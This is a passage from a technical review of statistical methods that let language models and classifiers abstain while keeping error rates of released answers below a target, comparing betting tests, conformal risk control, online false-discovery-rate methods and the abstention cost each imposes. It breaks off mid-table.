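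The method needs fewer labels because it chooses which questions to label. Xu and colleagues show that the labeling probability q should be proportional to the standard deviation of the error, given the question. For right-or-wrong answers, this standard deviation is highest when the answer has a 50% chance of being wrong and close to zero when the outcome is almost certain. The method can also subtract a predicted error from each result to reduce noise. Bad predictions delay certification but don't make it invalid.

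They tested this on simulated data and on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a target of 10% and labels for at most 30% of cases. With the same number of labels, both targeted strategies got closer to the ideal threshold than labelling everything or labelling at random. Under every strategy, fewer than the permitted 5% of runs ever used an unsafe threshold. The researchers suggest using the method to decide which language-model outputs are safe to release, but did not test this.

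Controlling the joint error rate also removes the need to divide δ among thresholds. Because this rate never rises as the threshold increases, Xu and colleagues can require every stricter threshold to pass before a given one can. An unsafe threshold then passes only if the wealth at the boundary between safe and unsafe thresholds reaches 1/δ by chance. Their proof assumes that the questions are independent and come from an unchanging source.

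### Anytime-valid conformal risk control

Hultberg and colleagues replace the wealth calculation with an explicit margin. Their theorem covers any bounded loss that never rises as the method becomes more cautious, so it applies to the joint error rate but not to selective risk. For right-or-wrong answers and a target of at most 50%, the rule picks the lowest threshold whose observed joint error rate is at most α − γ_n, where

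$$\gamma_n=1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\left[2\ln\!\Big(1+\log_2\frac nm\Big)+\ln\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta}\right]}$$

and m is the smallest number of labelled questions at which the margin is no larger than α. With independent questions from one source, the probability that the true joint error rate ever exceeds α is at most δ. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, m is 66, and the system has to abstain on everything until it has that many labels.

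The proof also only has to cover the boundary between safe and unsafe thresholds, because the rule can't choose a more lenient threshold as long as the observed error rate at the boundary stays above α − γ_n. To cover all sample sizes, the proof divides them into blocks that double in length, from m to 2m, 2m to 4m and so on. It applies Ville's inequality within each block and gives later blocks smaller shares of δ, which produces the term with two logarithms.

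The table shows how many wrong accepted answers three rules allow at α = 10% and δ = 5%. The middle rule has a fixed-size margin from Duchi, which Hultberg and colleagues use for comparison.

| Labelled questions | Conformal risk control (on average) | Fixed-size margin (one date) | Anytime-valid margin (all dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 72 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 922 | 880 |

Moving from an average guarantee to a high-probability one takes more additional calibration data here than extending the high-probability guarantee to every sample size. In simulations with a 5% target, many runs with the fixed-size margin exceeded the target at some sample size, while most runs with the new margin never did. On ImageNet, the new method needed only slightly more calibration data than the fixed-size method to produce equally small prediction sets. The experiments did not include language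 models.

The theorem also extends to a known shift if the operator reweights the calibration set as described earlier. The margin then grows with the squared weights. In a simulated shift, the error rate approached its target much more slowly than without a shift. The guarantee requires the exact weights, which are not known for text.

### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo apply the betting rule to selective risk in language models. Their motivating example is a hospital that runs and continually fine-tunes its own medical model, under a contract that limits the error rate of released answers at all times. An automatic checker grades every answer, released or withheld. The method uses 15 thresholds and self-consistency scores computed from five samples.

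With probability at least 1 − 2δ, selective risk is provably at most α plus a remainder at all times. The remainder shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of answers accepted so far.

The theorem also assumes that a threshold stays safe once it becomes safe. In the basic version, a threshold that passes remains available permanently, so the system keeps answering as before even if the questions become harder. A second version cancels all certificates at scheduled times and starts again. Rebuilding the evidence takes about 100–400 rounds after each restart, and the guarantee still requires conditions to change little between restarts.

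The main experiment covered eight benchmarks in subjects such as medicine, law and finance, with six targets from 5% to 30% and ten streams for each combination. None of the 480 streams had a violation. In 15 of the 48 combinations, the system answered nothing. In another 15, the target was above the model's base error rate, so the system didn't need to abstain. That leaves 18 combinations as useful evidence. On MedQA with a 20% target, for example, the system answered 39.4% of questions and got 11.4% of those wrong, compared with a base error rate of 31.5%.

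The checks were also lenient in two ways that matter for the hospital. Violations during the first 500 accepted answers did not count, although Khosravi and Huo argue that such a contract specifically forbids an early cluster of failures. Each stream also repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, which gave the method much more time to certify a threshold than a single pass.

In five further tests, the researchers fine-tuned the models between batches of questions, then replayed the results in five shuffled passes. Shuffling mixed answers from earlier and later versions of the model, which removed much of the drift. In the mathematics test, the error rate of accepted answers reached 57.7% in at least one run, against a target of 40%. The paper records no violation because in this test it counts only error rates above the target plus the remainder. With a 20% target, the system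 answered 4.3% of 4,000 questions, or about 170 per run on average, so at most 6 of the 20 runs could have reached the 500 accepted answers at which checking began.

Khosravi and Huo also arranged questions in 16 adversarial orders. Again there were no violations, but the system answered no questions in 9 of the 16 orders. This contradicts the abstract, which presents the method as avoiding both violations and total refusal in every test.

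### Kotte's monitor for arbitrary shifts

Kotte's full-feedback monitor allows the questions to change in any way. For each threshold, it takes the observed error rate of all past answers that scored at least that high and adds an anytime-valid margin. The system answers questions that score at or above the lowest threshold where this total is at most α. A threshold that meets this condition can later fail it if errors accumulate, whereas certificates in the basic version of Conformal Selective Acting don't lapse.

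The monitor had no violations on the 16 transfers between datasets, while fixed and adaptive thresholds each failed 14 times. But its average abstention rate was 100% to the nearest percentage point. A system that never answered would also have had no violations, so these runs don't show that the monitor can separate good answers from bad ones. Abstaining was still reasonable, since the models' base error rates were far above the 10% target.

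Kotte therefore also ran the monitor on streams with achievable targets, where it answered 65–97% of inputs. The 65% comes from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model extracting data in JSON, a structured text format, with a 10% target. The system released 388 of 600 outputs, all correct. The margin accounts for all 212 outputs it withheld, because a monitor that watches one threshold with δ = 10% needs 212 answers to pass, even if all of them are correct. If 200 thresholds had shared δ, it would have needed 509.

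The figures of 96% and 97% come from finding names in news articles with a 40% target. The two models had base error rates of 24% and 26%, so they could have answered every input and still met the target. Only one achievable stream included a change of dataset, from news to social media. The target was again 40%, and the model's base error rate was 44%. The monitor answered 56% of inputs without a violation, which is outside the advertised range. This stream is the only evidence that the monitor can answer usefully after a shift.

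The certificate limits the average chance of error over all past answers above a threshold, released or not, rather than the selective risk. Suppose the system withholds a model's first 212 answers, all of them correct, and then releases the next one, which is wrong. Its selective risk is 100%, while the average that the certificate limits could be below 1%.

### Compared with threshold tracking

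The table compares these guarantees with OnlineSCI's.

| Method | What stays below the limit | Allowed changes in the stream | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | True joint error rate of the current threshold | None | A random sample of all answers |
| Hultberg and colleagues | True joint error rate of the current threshold | A known shift | All calibration answers |
| Khosravi and Huo | Selective risk, with a remainder | Changes that keep safe thresholds safe | All answers, or a random sample |
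| Kotte | Average chance of error of past answers above the threshold | Any | All answers |
| OnlineSCI | Selective risk, with a remainder | Any | Accepted answers only |

OnlineSCI has the tighter limit on the total number of mistakes. At a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, its limit is 21 extra mistakes. Khosravi and Huo's proof with δ = 5% gives a limit of about 62 after 1,000 accepted answers, and this limit can fail with a probability of up to 10%.

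OnlineSCI also reacts faster to a sudden rise in errors. Suppose a system has accepted 10,000 answers with a 2% error rate when its database goes down and every later answer is wrong. With Kotte's monitor, a single threshold and δ = 10%, the system would release about 710 wrong answers before the average became too high. With the basic version of Conformal Selective Acting, it would never stop. With OnlineSCI, it would stop after at most 23 wrong answers, provided the threshold was at least 0 when the failure began.

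Unlike OnlineSCI, the betting methods provide evidence about the current threshold. OnlineSCI lowers its threshold after a good period and raises it again after mistakes, so a low error rate so far doesn't mean that the current threshold is safe. If the source of questions is stable, a threshold that has passed a betting test probably has a true error rate below α on future questions too. However, the betting methods abstain on every question at first, and they require correctness labels even for answers that no user saw.

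An operator who has only users' ratings can still use a bet in the opposite direction as an alarm. The wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + κ(error − α) after each accepted answer, where error is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Kotte proves that if each accepted answer has at most a chance α of being wrong, the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With α = 10%, δ = 5% and κ = 1, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20. This takes five mistakes in a row at the start, but 22 after 100 correct answers, because correct answers shrink the wealth. When Kotte used a betting monitor of this kind to control releases on the 16 transfers, it missed the target in 14, because errors could be discovered only by releasing the answers.

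## Treating each accepted answer as a statistical discovery

OnlineSCI adjusts one threshold after each mistake, and betting tests certify a threshold before the system uses it. A third approach tests every answer separately. The null hypothesis is "this answer is wrong", and the system releases the answer only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. Each released answer is then a statistical discovery, so an operator can use existing statistical methods for controlling the false discovery rate over a long series of tests.

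### A p-value from past mistakes

Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, measure the evidence by comparing the new answer with past wrong ones. The conformal p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{past wrong answers that scored at least as high}}{1+\text{all past wrong answers}}$$

Suppose the model has made nine mistakes, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.30. A new answer scores 0.90. One mistake scored at least that high, so p = (1 + 1)/(1 + 9) = 20%. An answer scoring 0.97 would get p = 10%, the lowest value possible with nine mistakes.

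By the rank argument, if wrong answers are exchangeable, a wrong answer has at most a 20% chance of getting a p-value of 20% or less. The 20% is not the probability that this answer is wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. In this example, accepting every answer with p ≤ 20% is the same as accepting every answer with a score above 0.88, so the test is still a threshold on the score.

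### Why a 5% test can give a 53% error rate

Accepting every answer with p ≤ 5% limits the share of wrong answers that are accepted. It does not guarantee an operator a selective risk of 5%, because selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about obscure facts and gets 900 wrong. The test accepts about 5% of the wrong answers, or 45. If it also accepts 40% of the 100 right ones, the system releases 85 answers, and 53% of them are wrong. On 1,000 easier questions with a base error rate of 20%, the same test would release 10 wrong answers and 320 right ones, a selective risk of 3%. The correct testing level therefore depends on the base error rate, which may change during the stream.

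### Spending and earning a testing budget

Online testing methods don't need to know the base error rate. They give each question t its own level α_t and accept the answer if its p-value is at most α_t. A wrong answer passes with a probability of at most α_t, so the expected number of wrong accepted answers is at most the sum of all the levels. LORD++, which Ramdas and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps that sum in proportion to the number of acceptances:

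$$\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_t}{\max(1,\text{accepted answers})}\le\alpha$$

Every question uses up some of the budget, and each acceptance adds to it. The system starts with part of α, receives the rest after its first acceptance, and receives another α after each later one. It spreads each amount over the following questions in fixed, shrinking shares. This budget is an allowance for mistakes, unlike the gambler's wealth in a betting test, which measures evidence.

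In their experiments, Lu and colleagues start with half of α and make the j-th share proportional to 1/j^1.6. For a 10% target, the first question gets a level of 2.2%. If the system accepts nothing, the level falls to 0.38% by the third question and 0.055% by the tenth. With 200 past mistakes, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so from the third question onwards even the most confident answer would fail. New mistakes lower the minimum p-value, but the level falls faster. Breaking ties at random gives the top-ranked answer a p-value between 0 and 0.5%, so it would still pass occasionally.

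SAFFRON, from 2018, uses less of its budget on right answers. It deducts nothing for a question whose p-value is at or below a cut-off, usually 50%, and deducts double the level for the others. A wrong answer's p-value is about equally likely to fall on either side of the cut-off, so the average deduction for wrong answers is unchanged. Right answers tend to have low p-values, so most of them use none of the budget.

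### What the verdicts change

For every question, LORD++ deducts from its error allowance as if the model's answer were wrong. If a verdict later shows that the answer was right, accepting it could not have been a mistake, so the deduction was unnecessary. Lu and colleagues therefore restore the deducted amount and spread it over later questions.

The table compares LORD++ with its feedback version on four invented questions, with a 10% target and the shares described above.

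| Question | p-value | Model's answer | LORD++ level | Decision | Level with refunds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Right | 2.2% | Abstains | 2.2% | Abstains |
| 2 | 1.2% | Right | 0.7% | Abstains | 1.7% | Accepts |
| 3 | 3% | Right | 0.4% | Abstains | 3.6% | Accepts |
| 4 | 30% | Wrong | 0.2% | Abstains | 7.3% | Abstains |

The refund from question 1 gives the feedback version just enough budget to accept the second answer. That acceptance adds new budget, which lets it accept the third. The 7.3% it spends on question 4 is never refunded because that answer was wrong.

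SAFFRON benefits less from feedback because it gets refunds only for right answers with p-values above the cut-off. When feedback covers only accepted answers, SAFFRON gets no refunds, because every accepted answer has a p-value at or below the cut-off.

Each answer judged wrong also joins the pool of past mistakes, whether or not the system released it. With full and immediate feedback, this makes the p-values of wrong answers independent of one another. If the pool were fixed, any chance bias in it would distort every later p-value in the same direction.

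Feedback can also help an operator choose between confidence scores. Lu and colleagues pick the score that has given past right answers the lowest average p-value, with more weight on recent answers. Picking whichever score gives the current answer the lowest p-value would be invalid, because with three independent scores and a level of 5%, a wrong answer would pass 14% of the time.

### The version with a proof

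Lu and colleagues prove that the feedback methods keep the false discovery rate at or below α at every moment if the p-values meet the usual independence conditions. Conformal p-values from a growing pool don't meet all of these conditions. The p-values of wrong answers are independent of one another, but they may depend on the system's decisions about right answers, and those decisions affect the levels.

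The theorem for conformal p-values therefore covers only a "safe" version, which controls the marginal false discovery rate. This version adds new budget only when an accepted answer turns out to be wrong. When an accepted answer is right, it returns only the level used to test that answer.

This rule is extremely restrictive. Let s₀ be the starting budget and V the number of wrong accepted answers. The safe version of LORD++ can spend at most s₀ + αV on wrong answers, and the average amount it spends on them equals the average of V. The average of V is therefore at most s₀/(1 − α), however long the stream. With a 20% target and a starting budget of 10%, this limit is 0.125, or on average at most one wrong accepted answer per eight streams, so the system has to withhold almost every answer.

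The main simulation with conformal p-values confirms this. Lu and colleagues drew cases from two overlapping groups, and the task was to accept only members of one group, which stood in for correct answers. Each run had 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and a target of 20%. The table shows the share of acceptable cases that each method accepted, averaged over 500 runs.

| Method | 10% of cases acceptable | 50% | 80% |
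|---|---|---|---|
| LORD++ | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| LORD++ with feedback | 4.9% | 79.2% | 86.0% |
| LORD++ with feedback, safe version | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| SAFFRON | 7.7% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| SAFFRON with feedback | 8.5% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| SAFFRON with feedback, safe version | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Every method kept its average error rate below 20%. But Lu and colleagues leave open whether the versions that accept more answers always control the error rate with these p-values, so an operator has to choose between proven error control and a useful answer rate.

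They also tested the methods on job applications, diabetes screening, incomes and aircraft noise, with a target of 30%. On the job applications, the feedback version of LORD++ accepted 30.8% of suitable candidates, while SAFFRON accepted 0.1% and LORD++ almost none. But the feedback methods used the best of three scores and the older methods used one picked at random, so the comparison overstates the benefit of refunds. A simulation with a 5% target separates the two effects. For SAFFRON, refunds raised the share of accepted cases only from 28.0% to 28.9%, and choosing the score raised it to 42.1%. For LORD++, refunds had the larger effect, raising the share from 0.2% to 29.7%, and choosing the score raised it to 39.5%.

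Dependence between neighbouring questions is a more serious problem. In a simulation with ready-made p-values, tests came in correlated blocks of ten and a fifth of the cases were acceptable. SAFFRON's error rate was 31% against a target of 10%, with or without feedback. A version adjusted for dependence lowered the error rate to 3.5%, but it accepted 27% of acceptable cases instead of 42%. A user who asks ten questions in a row about one topic could create such a block.

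### An algorithm for language models

Lu and colleagues also adapt their method to language models. Their examples include a model that writes reports on medical scans, where a report counts as wrong if it is not similar enough to an expert's. This extends conformal alignment, an earlier method for batches of outputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator collects generated reports with matching expert reports, measures the similarity of each pair, and uses part of the data to train a predictor of that similarity.
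2. The wrong reports in the rest of the data form the initial pool of mistakes.
3. For each new report, the predicted similarity serves as the confidence score. The system computes a p-value and releases the report if the p-value is at most the current level.
4. When the expert's report arrives, the system updates its budget and, if the generated report was wrong, adds it to the pool.

Lu and colleagues do not test this algorithm on a language model. Because the algorithm uses the safe levels, it would probably release very few reports. It also needs an expert's report for every scan, even when the system has already released its own, which removes much of the reason for automating the work.

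The expert's report may also arrive late. In a simulation with ready-made p-values, a 10% target and 80% of cases acceptable, a delay of ten cases reduced the share accepted from 77.5% to 32.6% for LORD++ with feedback and from 74.1% to 65.4% for SAFFRON with feedback. For conformal p-values, the proof requires splitting a stream with a delay of ten into eleven separate streams, each with its own pool and an eleventh of the target level.

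When only accepted answers received verdicts, refunds still raised LORD++'s share of accepted cases from 6.6% to 76.5% in the same kind of simulation. But the simulation again used ready-made p-values. A conformal pool would receive only the mistakes the system had released, which tend to have high scores. New answers would rank lower against that pool, so the system would withhold more of them.

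### The dispute over which past cases to reuse

A hospital might also want an interval for how similar each released report is to what an expert would write. To calibrate such intervals, the operator needs past cases comparable to those the system releases. This is difficult if the release rule keeps changing in response to the system's own decisions.

In *CAP*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) propose a way to choose these cases. A past case qualifies if the current rule selects it and the rule in force when it arrived treats it and the new case alike. In the December 2024 version, they claim that, for any data distribution, the resulting intervals miss the true value at most a share α of the time among selected cases. In one simulated run with a 10% target, 7.6% of CAP's intervals missed, compared with 21.0% for ordinary conformal prediction. A budget method based on LORD missed 1.6%, but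 its intervals were much wider.

Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, show that this claim is false in general. The rank argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be interchangeable as a group. Bao and colleagues check what happens when the new case swaps places with one calibration case, but the swap can also change which other cases qualify.

To see the problem, suppose the rule selects scores above 0.5 on question 1, scores above 0.7 on question 2, and every score on question 3. The three questions score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in that order, so the system selects all three. To calibrate question 3, CAP keeps both earlier questions, because the rule for question 1 selects both 0.6 and 0.9, and the rule for question 2 selects both 0.8 and 0.9.

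Now suppose the same scores arrive in the order 0.9, 0.8, 0.6. The system again selects all three. But the rule for question 2 selects 0.8 and would reject 0.6, so CAP drops question 2. This leaves one case in the calibration set, compared with two under the earlier order, even though exchangeable data make the two orders equally likely.

An asymmetry of this kind doesn't always raise the miss rate, so Sale and Ramdas also ran simulations. In one, the system reported an interval only if it had selected more than 16 of the previous 20 cases. Over a million runs, CAP's choice of calibration cases did not keep the miss rate to the 40% target. It also failed in a longer simulation with a less contrived rule. These simulations refute the general claim, but because they used such a high target and artificial data, they reveal little about how large the error would be in a real system.

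Their repair, EXPRESS, keeps a past case only if every earlier rule would have treated it and the new case alike. In the first order above, it keeps only the question that scored 0.8, because the rule for question 2 would have turned down 0.6. This restores the guarantee, but fewer cases qualify as the rules accumulate. In the million-run simulation, about 18% of EXPRESS's intervals were infinitely long because too few cases were left. One variant considers only the last k cases, and another combines EXPRESS with a fixed initial calibration set. Both keep the guarantee and produce far fewer infinite intervals. Both teams prove that using the fixed set alone is also valid, but that set never grows.

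The repair applies only to rules that depend on past decisions to select or abstain. EXPRESS's proof therefore doesn't cover OnlineSCI or the feedback versions of LORD++ and SAFFRON, which also use whether the accepted answers were right. OnlineSCI's bound doesn't depend on that proof, because the sum behind the bound holds however the operator chose the calibration cases. For the same reason, the dispute doesn't affect a second version of CAP, which adjusts its working level after each selected case.

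### Compared with threshold tracking

The table compares the safe feedback method, the only one with a proof for conformal p-values, with OnlineSCI.

| | Safe budget method | OnlineSCI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the stream | Wrong answers are exchangeable | None |
| Verdicts needed | Every answer, at once or after a fixed delay | Accepted answers |
| What it limits | Marginal false discovery rate, at α | Realised selective risk, at α plus a remainder |
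| Main weakness | Accepts very few answers | Weak limit early on, and may stop answering permanently |

The budget method's assumption concerns only the wrong answers, so the base error rate and the scores of right answers can change freely. But the guarantee fails if the model's mistakes become more convincing. When Lu and colleagues simulated this by gradually moving the unacceptable cases towards the acceptable ones, error rates rose above the target in some settings. Limiting the pool to the last 200 cases made this worse, apparently because it made neighbouring p-values dependent.

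In *Online Individualized Treatment Selection under Partial Feedback*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to OnlineSCI's feedback requirements, because they observe a patient's response to a treatment only if the patient receives it. They prove that their method controls the false discovery rate in the long run, but they assume that patients are drawn independently from an unchanging source, and they assign some treatments at random to keep learning.

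Humbert and colleagues compared OnlineSCI with budget methods on 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The task was to accept cats and turn down cars and trucks, with a target of 10%. OnlineSCI accepted eight images, one of them wrongly, while LORD++, SAFFRON and a feedback version of LORD accepted none.

This illustrates how conservative budget methods can be, but 20 images are too few to rank the methods. One mistake in eight is 12.5%, above the target, and OnlineSCI's bound guarantees almost nothing for so few acceptances. Budget methods can also accept more. In Lu and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 cases, half of them acceptable, SAFFRON accepted 73.5% of the acceptable ones, though with a more lenient target of 20%.

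## The cost in rejected correct answers

An abstaining system usually withholds some correct answers. In the table of 100 questions, the system withheld 14 of the 80 correct answers to remove 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Error guarantees don't limit this loss, because a system that never answers meets every target. If a model is wrong too often, some abstention is unavoidable, but with a perfect confidence score the system would withhold only wrong answers. Real systems lose correct answers because their scores rank some wrong answers above right ones, because they leave a margin for statistical uncertainty, and because some methods use a stricter objective than the operator's target.

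### The least a system must withhold

Suppose a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong, and the operator wants a selective risk of at most α, which is lower than μ. If the system answers a share r of the questions, its wrong accepted answers can make up at most αr of all questions. It has to withhold every other wrong answer, and it withholds only 1 − r answers in total. Therefore

$$\mu\le\alpha r+(1-r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-r\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

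Kotte uses this abstention floor to check whether a target is realistic before calibrating anything. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a base error rate of 24% at picking out names in news articles. To meet a 10% error target, it has to abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. On Natural Questions, five smaller models had an average base error rate of 80.4%, which gives a floor of 78.2% for the same target. A better score or more calibration data can't lower these floors.

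A perfect confidence score reaches the minimum abstention rate without rejecting any correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions with 240 wrong answers, the system would withhold 156 wrong answers and release the other 844. Of those, 84 would be wrong, just under 10%. With 804 wrong answers, it would withhold 783 of them and release 217 answers, including all 196 correct ones. A high abstention rate therefore does not by itself show that the system is discarding correct answers.

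If the operator limits the joint error rate instead, the floor is μ − α, or 14% and 70.4% in these two cases.

The floor can be unattainable when outputs are partly right, as lists of names often are. If every list had 24% of its content wrong, any selection of lists would average 24% error, so a system with a 10% target would have to withhold them all. Kotte therefore splits the abstention that a given score requires into the floor, a gap due to partial errors, and a gap due to imperfect ranking. The gap due to partial errors is zero when each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

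A better model lowers the floor on the abstention rate. Across Kotte's tasks, the average base error rate was 49% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 36% for one with 14 billion. At a 10% target error rate, the floor is 43% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one.

The number of correct answers that a system actually loses follows from its base error rate, answer rate and selective risk:

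$$\text{rejected correct answers}=(1-\mu)-r\,(1-\text{selective risk})$$

In Lee and colleagues' test on individual claims, 52.2% of the claims were correct. ExAUL released 31.8% of all claims, and about three quarters of those were correct, or 23.8% of the total. The correct claims it withheld made up 28.5% of the total, which is more than half of all correct claims. ExAUL withheld 68% of all claims, while the floor for this target was 25%.

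### How well scores separate right from wrong

The usual measure of how well a score ranks answers is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score has 100%. The table gives Kotte's averages over several open models. Token margin is the average gap between the log-probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

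| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Names in news | Science exam questions | JSON extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 81.6% | 80.5% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| Token margin | 61.6% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| Length-normalised probability | 60.4% | 58.8% | 53.6% | 48.5% | 79.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 52.4% | 54.7% | 49.6% | 51.6% | 67.7% |

Self-consistency was the best of these scores on every task except JSON extraction. But on the science questions, even self-consistency was not far above chance, so a strict threshold would reject right and wrong answers in similar proportions.

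The figures for semantic entropy are probably too low. Kotte blames the crude grouping, which put answers together only if their wording matched exactly. That can't be the whole explanation, since self-consistency also counts matching samples and did far better. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, grouped answers that entailed each other and got AUROCs of 75% to 88% on TriviaQA with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a correctness probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. The probe's AUROCs were 75% to 89%. It did better than semantic entropy for Qwen, worse for Llama and Ministral, and equally well for Gemma, so an operator can't assume that the best score for one model will be the best for another.

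The choice of score affects how many correct answers users lose. Zhang and colleagues compared scores at the same answer rates, averaging over three models and three datasets. About 41% of the answers withheld using log-probability were correct, compared with 15% for semantic entropy. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the models answered correctly about 45% of the time on average. If so, withholding answers at random would have done almost as well as using log-probability.

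### Tied scores at the top

Meeting a strict error target depends mainly on the error rate among the highest-scoring answers, which AUROC doesn't measure separately. When GPT-5.4 answered Natural Questions in the ExAUL study, 44.5% of its answers tied for the top self-consistency score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. Any threshold that accepts answers must accept this whole group. Lowering the threshold adds less reliable answers, so only a threshold that rejects every answer meets a 10% target.

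This failure makes the system reject many correct answers. GPT-5.4 got 28.2% of the questions wrong, so the minimum abstention rate for a 10% error target is only 20.2%. A perfect score would let the system answer nearly 80% of the questions and keep every correct answer. With the actual score, the system has to withhold every answer to meet that target. Even at a target of 14.8%, it could release only the tied group, giving users correct answers to 37.9% of the questions when the model had answered 71.8% correctly.

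Releasing a random half of the tied answers wouldn't help, because about 14.8% of that half would also be wrong. The operator needs extra information that separates the tied answers. Drawing more than five samples per question might break some ties, but not if the model repeats the same mistake every time.

A score can have a respectable AUROC and still have this problem. Suppose 28% of a model's answers are wrong, and all of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones get the top score. The AUROC is 78%, but about 15% of the answers with the top score are wrong, and raising the threshold can't separate them from the right ones.

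Phillips and colleagues found similar ties. For Qwen on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, meaning that all the samples agreed. The probe gave these answers different scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones. In a test of Ministral on biomedical questions, entropy scores alone brought selective risk below 15% only when the system answered almost nothing. Combining them with the probe brought the risk below 15% while the system answered more questions. Across the study, the combination usually improved the trade-off between errors and answers, though it didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest medical dataset. The study's measure of missed targets assigns the model's base error rate to a system that answers nothing, which may exaggerate failures at very strict targets.

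Kotte also combined scores but gained much less. The average AUROC rose by 0.4 percentage points, and whenever none of the individual scores yielded a valid threshold, the combination didn't either. One possible reason is that Kotte's scores all came from the model's outputs, while the probe also used the model's internal activations.

### The price of statistical caution

Even with a good score, an operator who doesn't know the exact error rate at each threshold has to leave a margin. In the earlier calibration example with 1,000 questions and a 5% target, an operator who trusted the observed error rates would use τ = 0.6 and release 580 correct answers. COIN's choice of τ = 0.8 releases 292, and the betting test's choice of τ = 0.9 releases 198.

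More calibration data reduces the number of correct answers rejected because of caution, but not the number rejected because of poor ranking. If the operator had ten times as many calibration questions and the same error rates, both methods could use τ = 0.6.

Kotte measured how often models abstained on new data when their thresholds were set with each of three confidence bounds. In the 51 combinations of model, dataset, score and target where all three bounds found a valid threshold, the average abstention rate was 7.6% with Hoeffding's inequality, 6.9% with a bound that takes the variance of the errors into account (empirical Bernstein), and 6.2% with a betting test. The differences may be small because most of these combinations were probably easy cases in which the model was rarely wrong, since losses varied little in 47 of the 51.

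The bounds differed more in how often they found any valid threshold. Hoeffding's inequality found one in 51 of 716 combinations, empirical Bernstein in 72 and the betting test in 80. When a bound finds none, the system has to withhold every answer. In 29 combinations the betting test found a threshold and Hoeffding's inequality didn't, so the choice between them decided whether users got any answers. At a 40% target, however, Hoeffding's inequality succeeded most often, in 57 of 179 cases, compared with 55 for the betting test and 48 for empirical Bernstein.

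Caution can also push a system's error rate far below its target. On medical exam questions, Conformal Selective Acting had an error rate of 11.4% among accepted answers, against a 20% target, and it withheld about half of the correct answers. It abstained on about 61% of the questions, whereas a system with perfect ranking could have met the target by abstaining on 14.4%. Imperfect ranking caused part of the loss, but the gap between the error rate and the target suggests that caution contributed too.

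Stricter error targets require more accepted answers in the calibration set. With a fixed-size 95% bound, a threshold that makes no mistakes on that set needs 59 accepted answers to pass at a 5% target and 299 at a 1% target. These counts are for checking a threshold on a score that already exists.

Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, studied a harder task, in which a learner must learn from labelled examples both what to answer and when to abstain. Answering benefits the learner only if it is right with probability at least t, so a mistake counts K = 1/(1 − t) times as much as an abstention. At t = 0.9, K is 10. To reach a given average loss, a learner that never abstains then needs about ten times as many examples as it would if mistakes and abstentions counted equally.

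Abstaining doesn't improve the best achievable worst-case loss for thresholds up to t = 0.5. If a wrong answer has a loss of K and there are two possible labels, a coin flip has an average loss of K/2, which at these thresholds is no more than the loss of 1 for abstaining. Above 0.5, abstaining lowers the best achievable worst-case loss by a factor of between 1 and K/2, depending on the task. At t = 0.9, K is 10, so the factor is at most 5.

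Suppose the correct label changes from "no" to "yes" at an unknown point on a line. After n examples, the change must lie between two neighbouring examples, so the learner can abstain in that gap and answer everywhere else. The gap contains only about 2/n of future cases, however severe the penalty for mistakes. But suppose "yes" is correct only inside a short interval that contains none of the examples. The interval could lie almost anywhere, so the learner would have to abstain nearly everywhere to be sure of avoiding mistakes. Jiang proves that for intervals, with enough examples, abstaining lowers the loss only by a constant factor, so most of the factor K remains.

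Jiang's result shows that learning a higher confidence threshold can take few examples for one task and many for another. It assumes two labels, error-free examples and a fixed set of possible rules, and it doesn't give the number of questions an operator needs to calibrate a language model.

### An objective stricter than the target

ExAUL can also withhold correct answers because of the loss it minimises, which penalises an abstention c = α + 1/λ times as much as a mistake. With λ = √T, c approaches α as the number of questions T grows. For a 10% target, c is 10.6% for 30,000 questions and 10.1% for 3 million. The loss therefore approaches that of Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of α, under which the system should answer only when that particular answer's chance of error is below α. The operator set a weaker requirement, that the average error rate of all accepted answers be at most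 α.

Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the score divides 100 questions into three bands. The model is wrong on 2% of the 60 questions in the top band, 12% of the 20 in the middle band, and 50% of the 20 in the bottom band. The last column of the table gives the total loss, counting 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for an abstention.

| Bands answered | Answers | Mistakes | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld | Loss |
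|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 86.4 | 10.0 |
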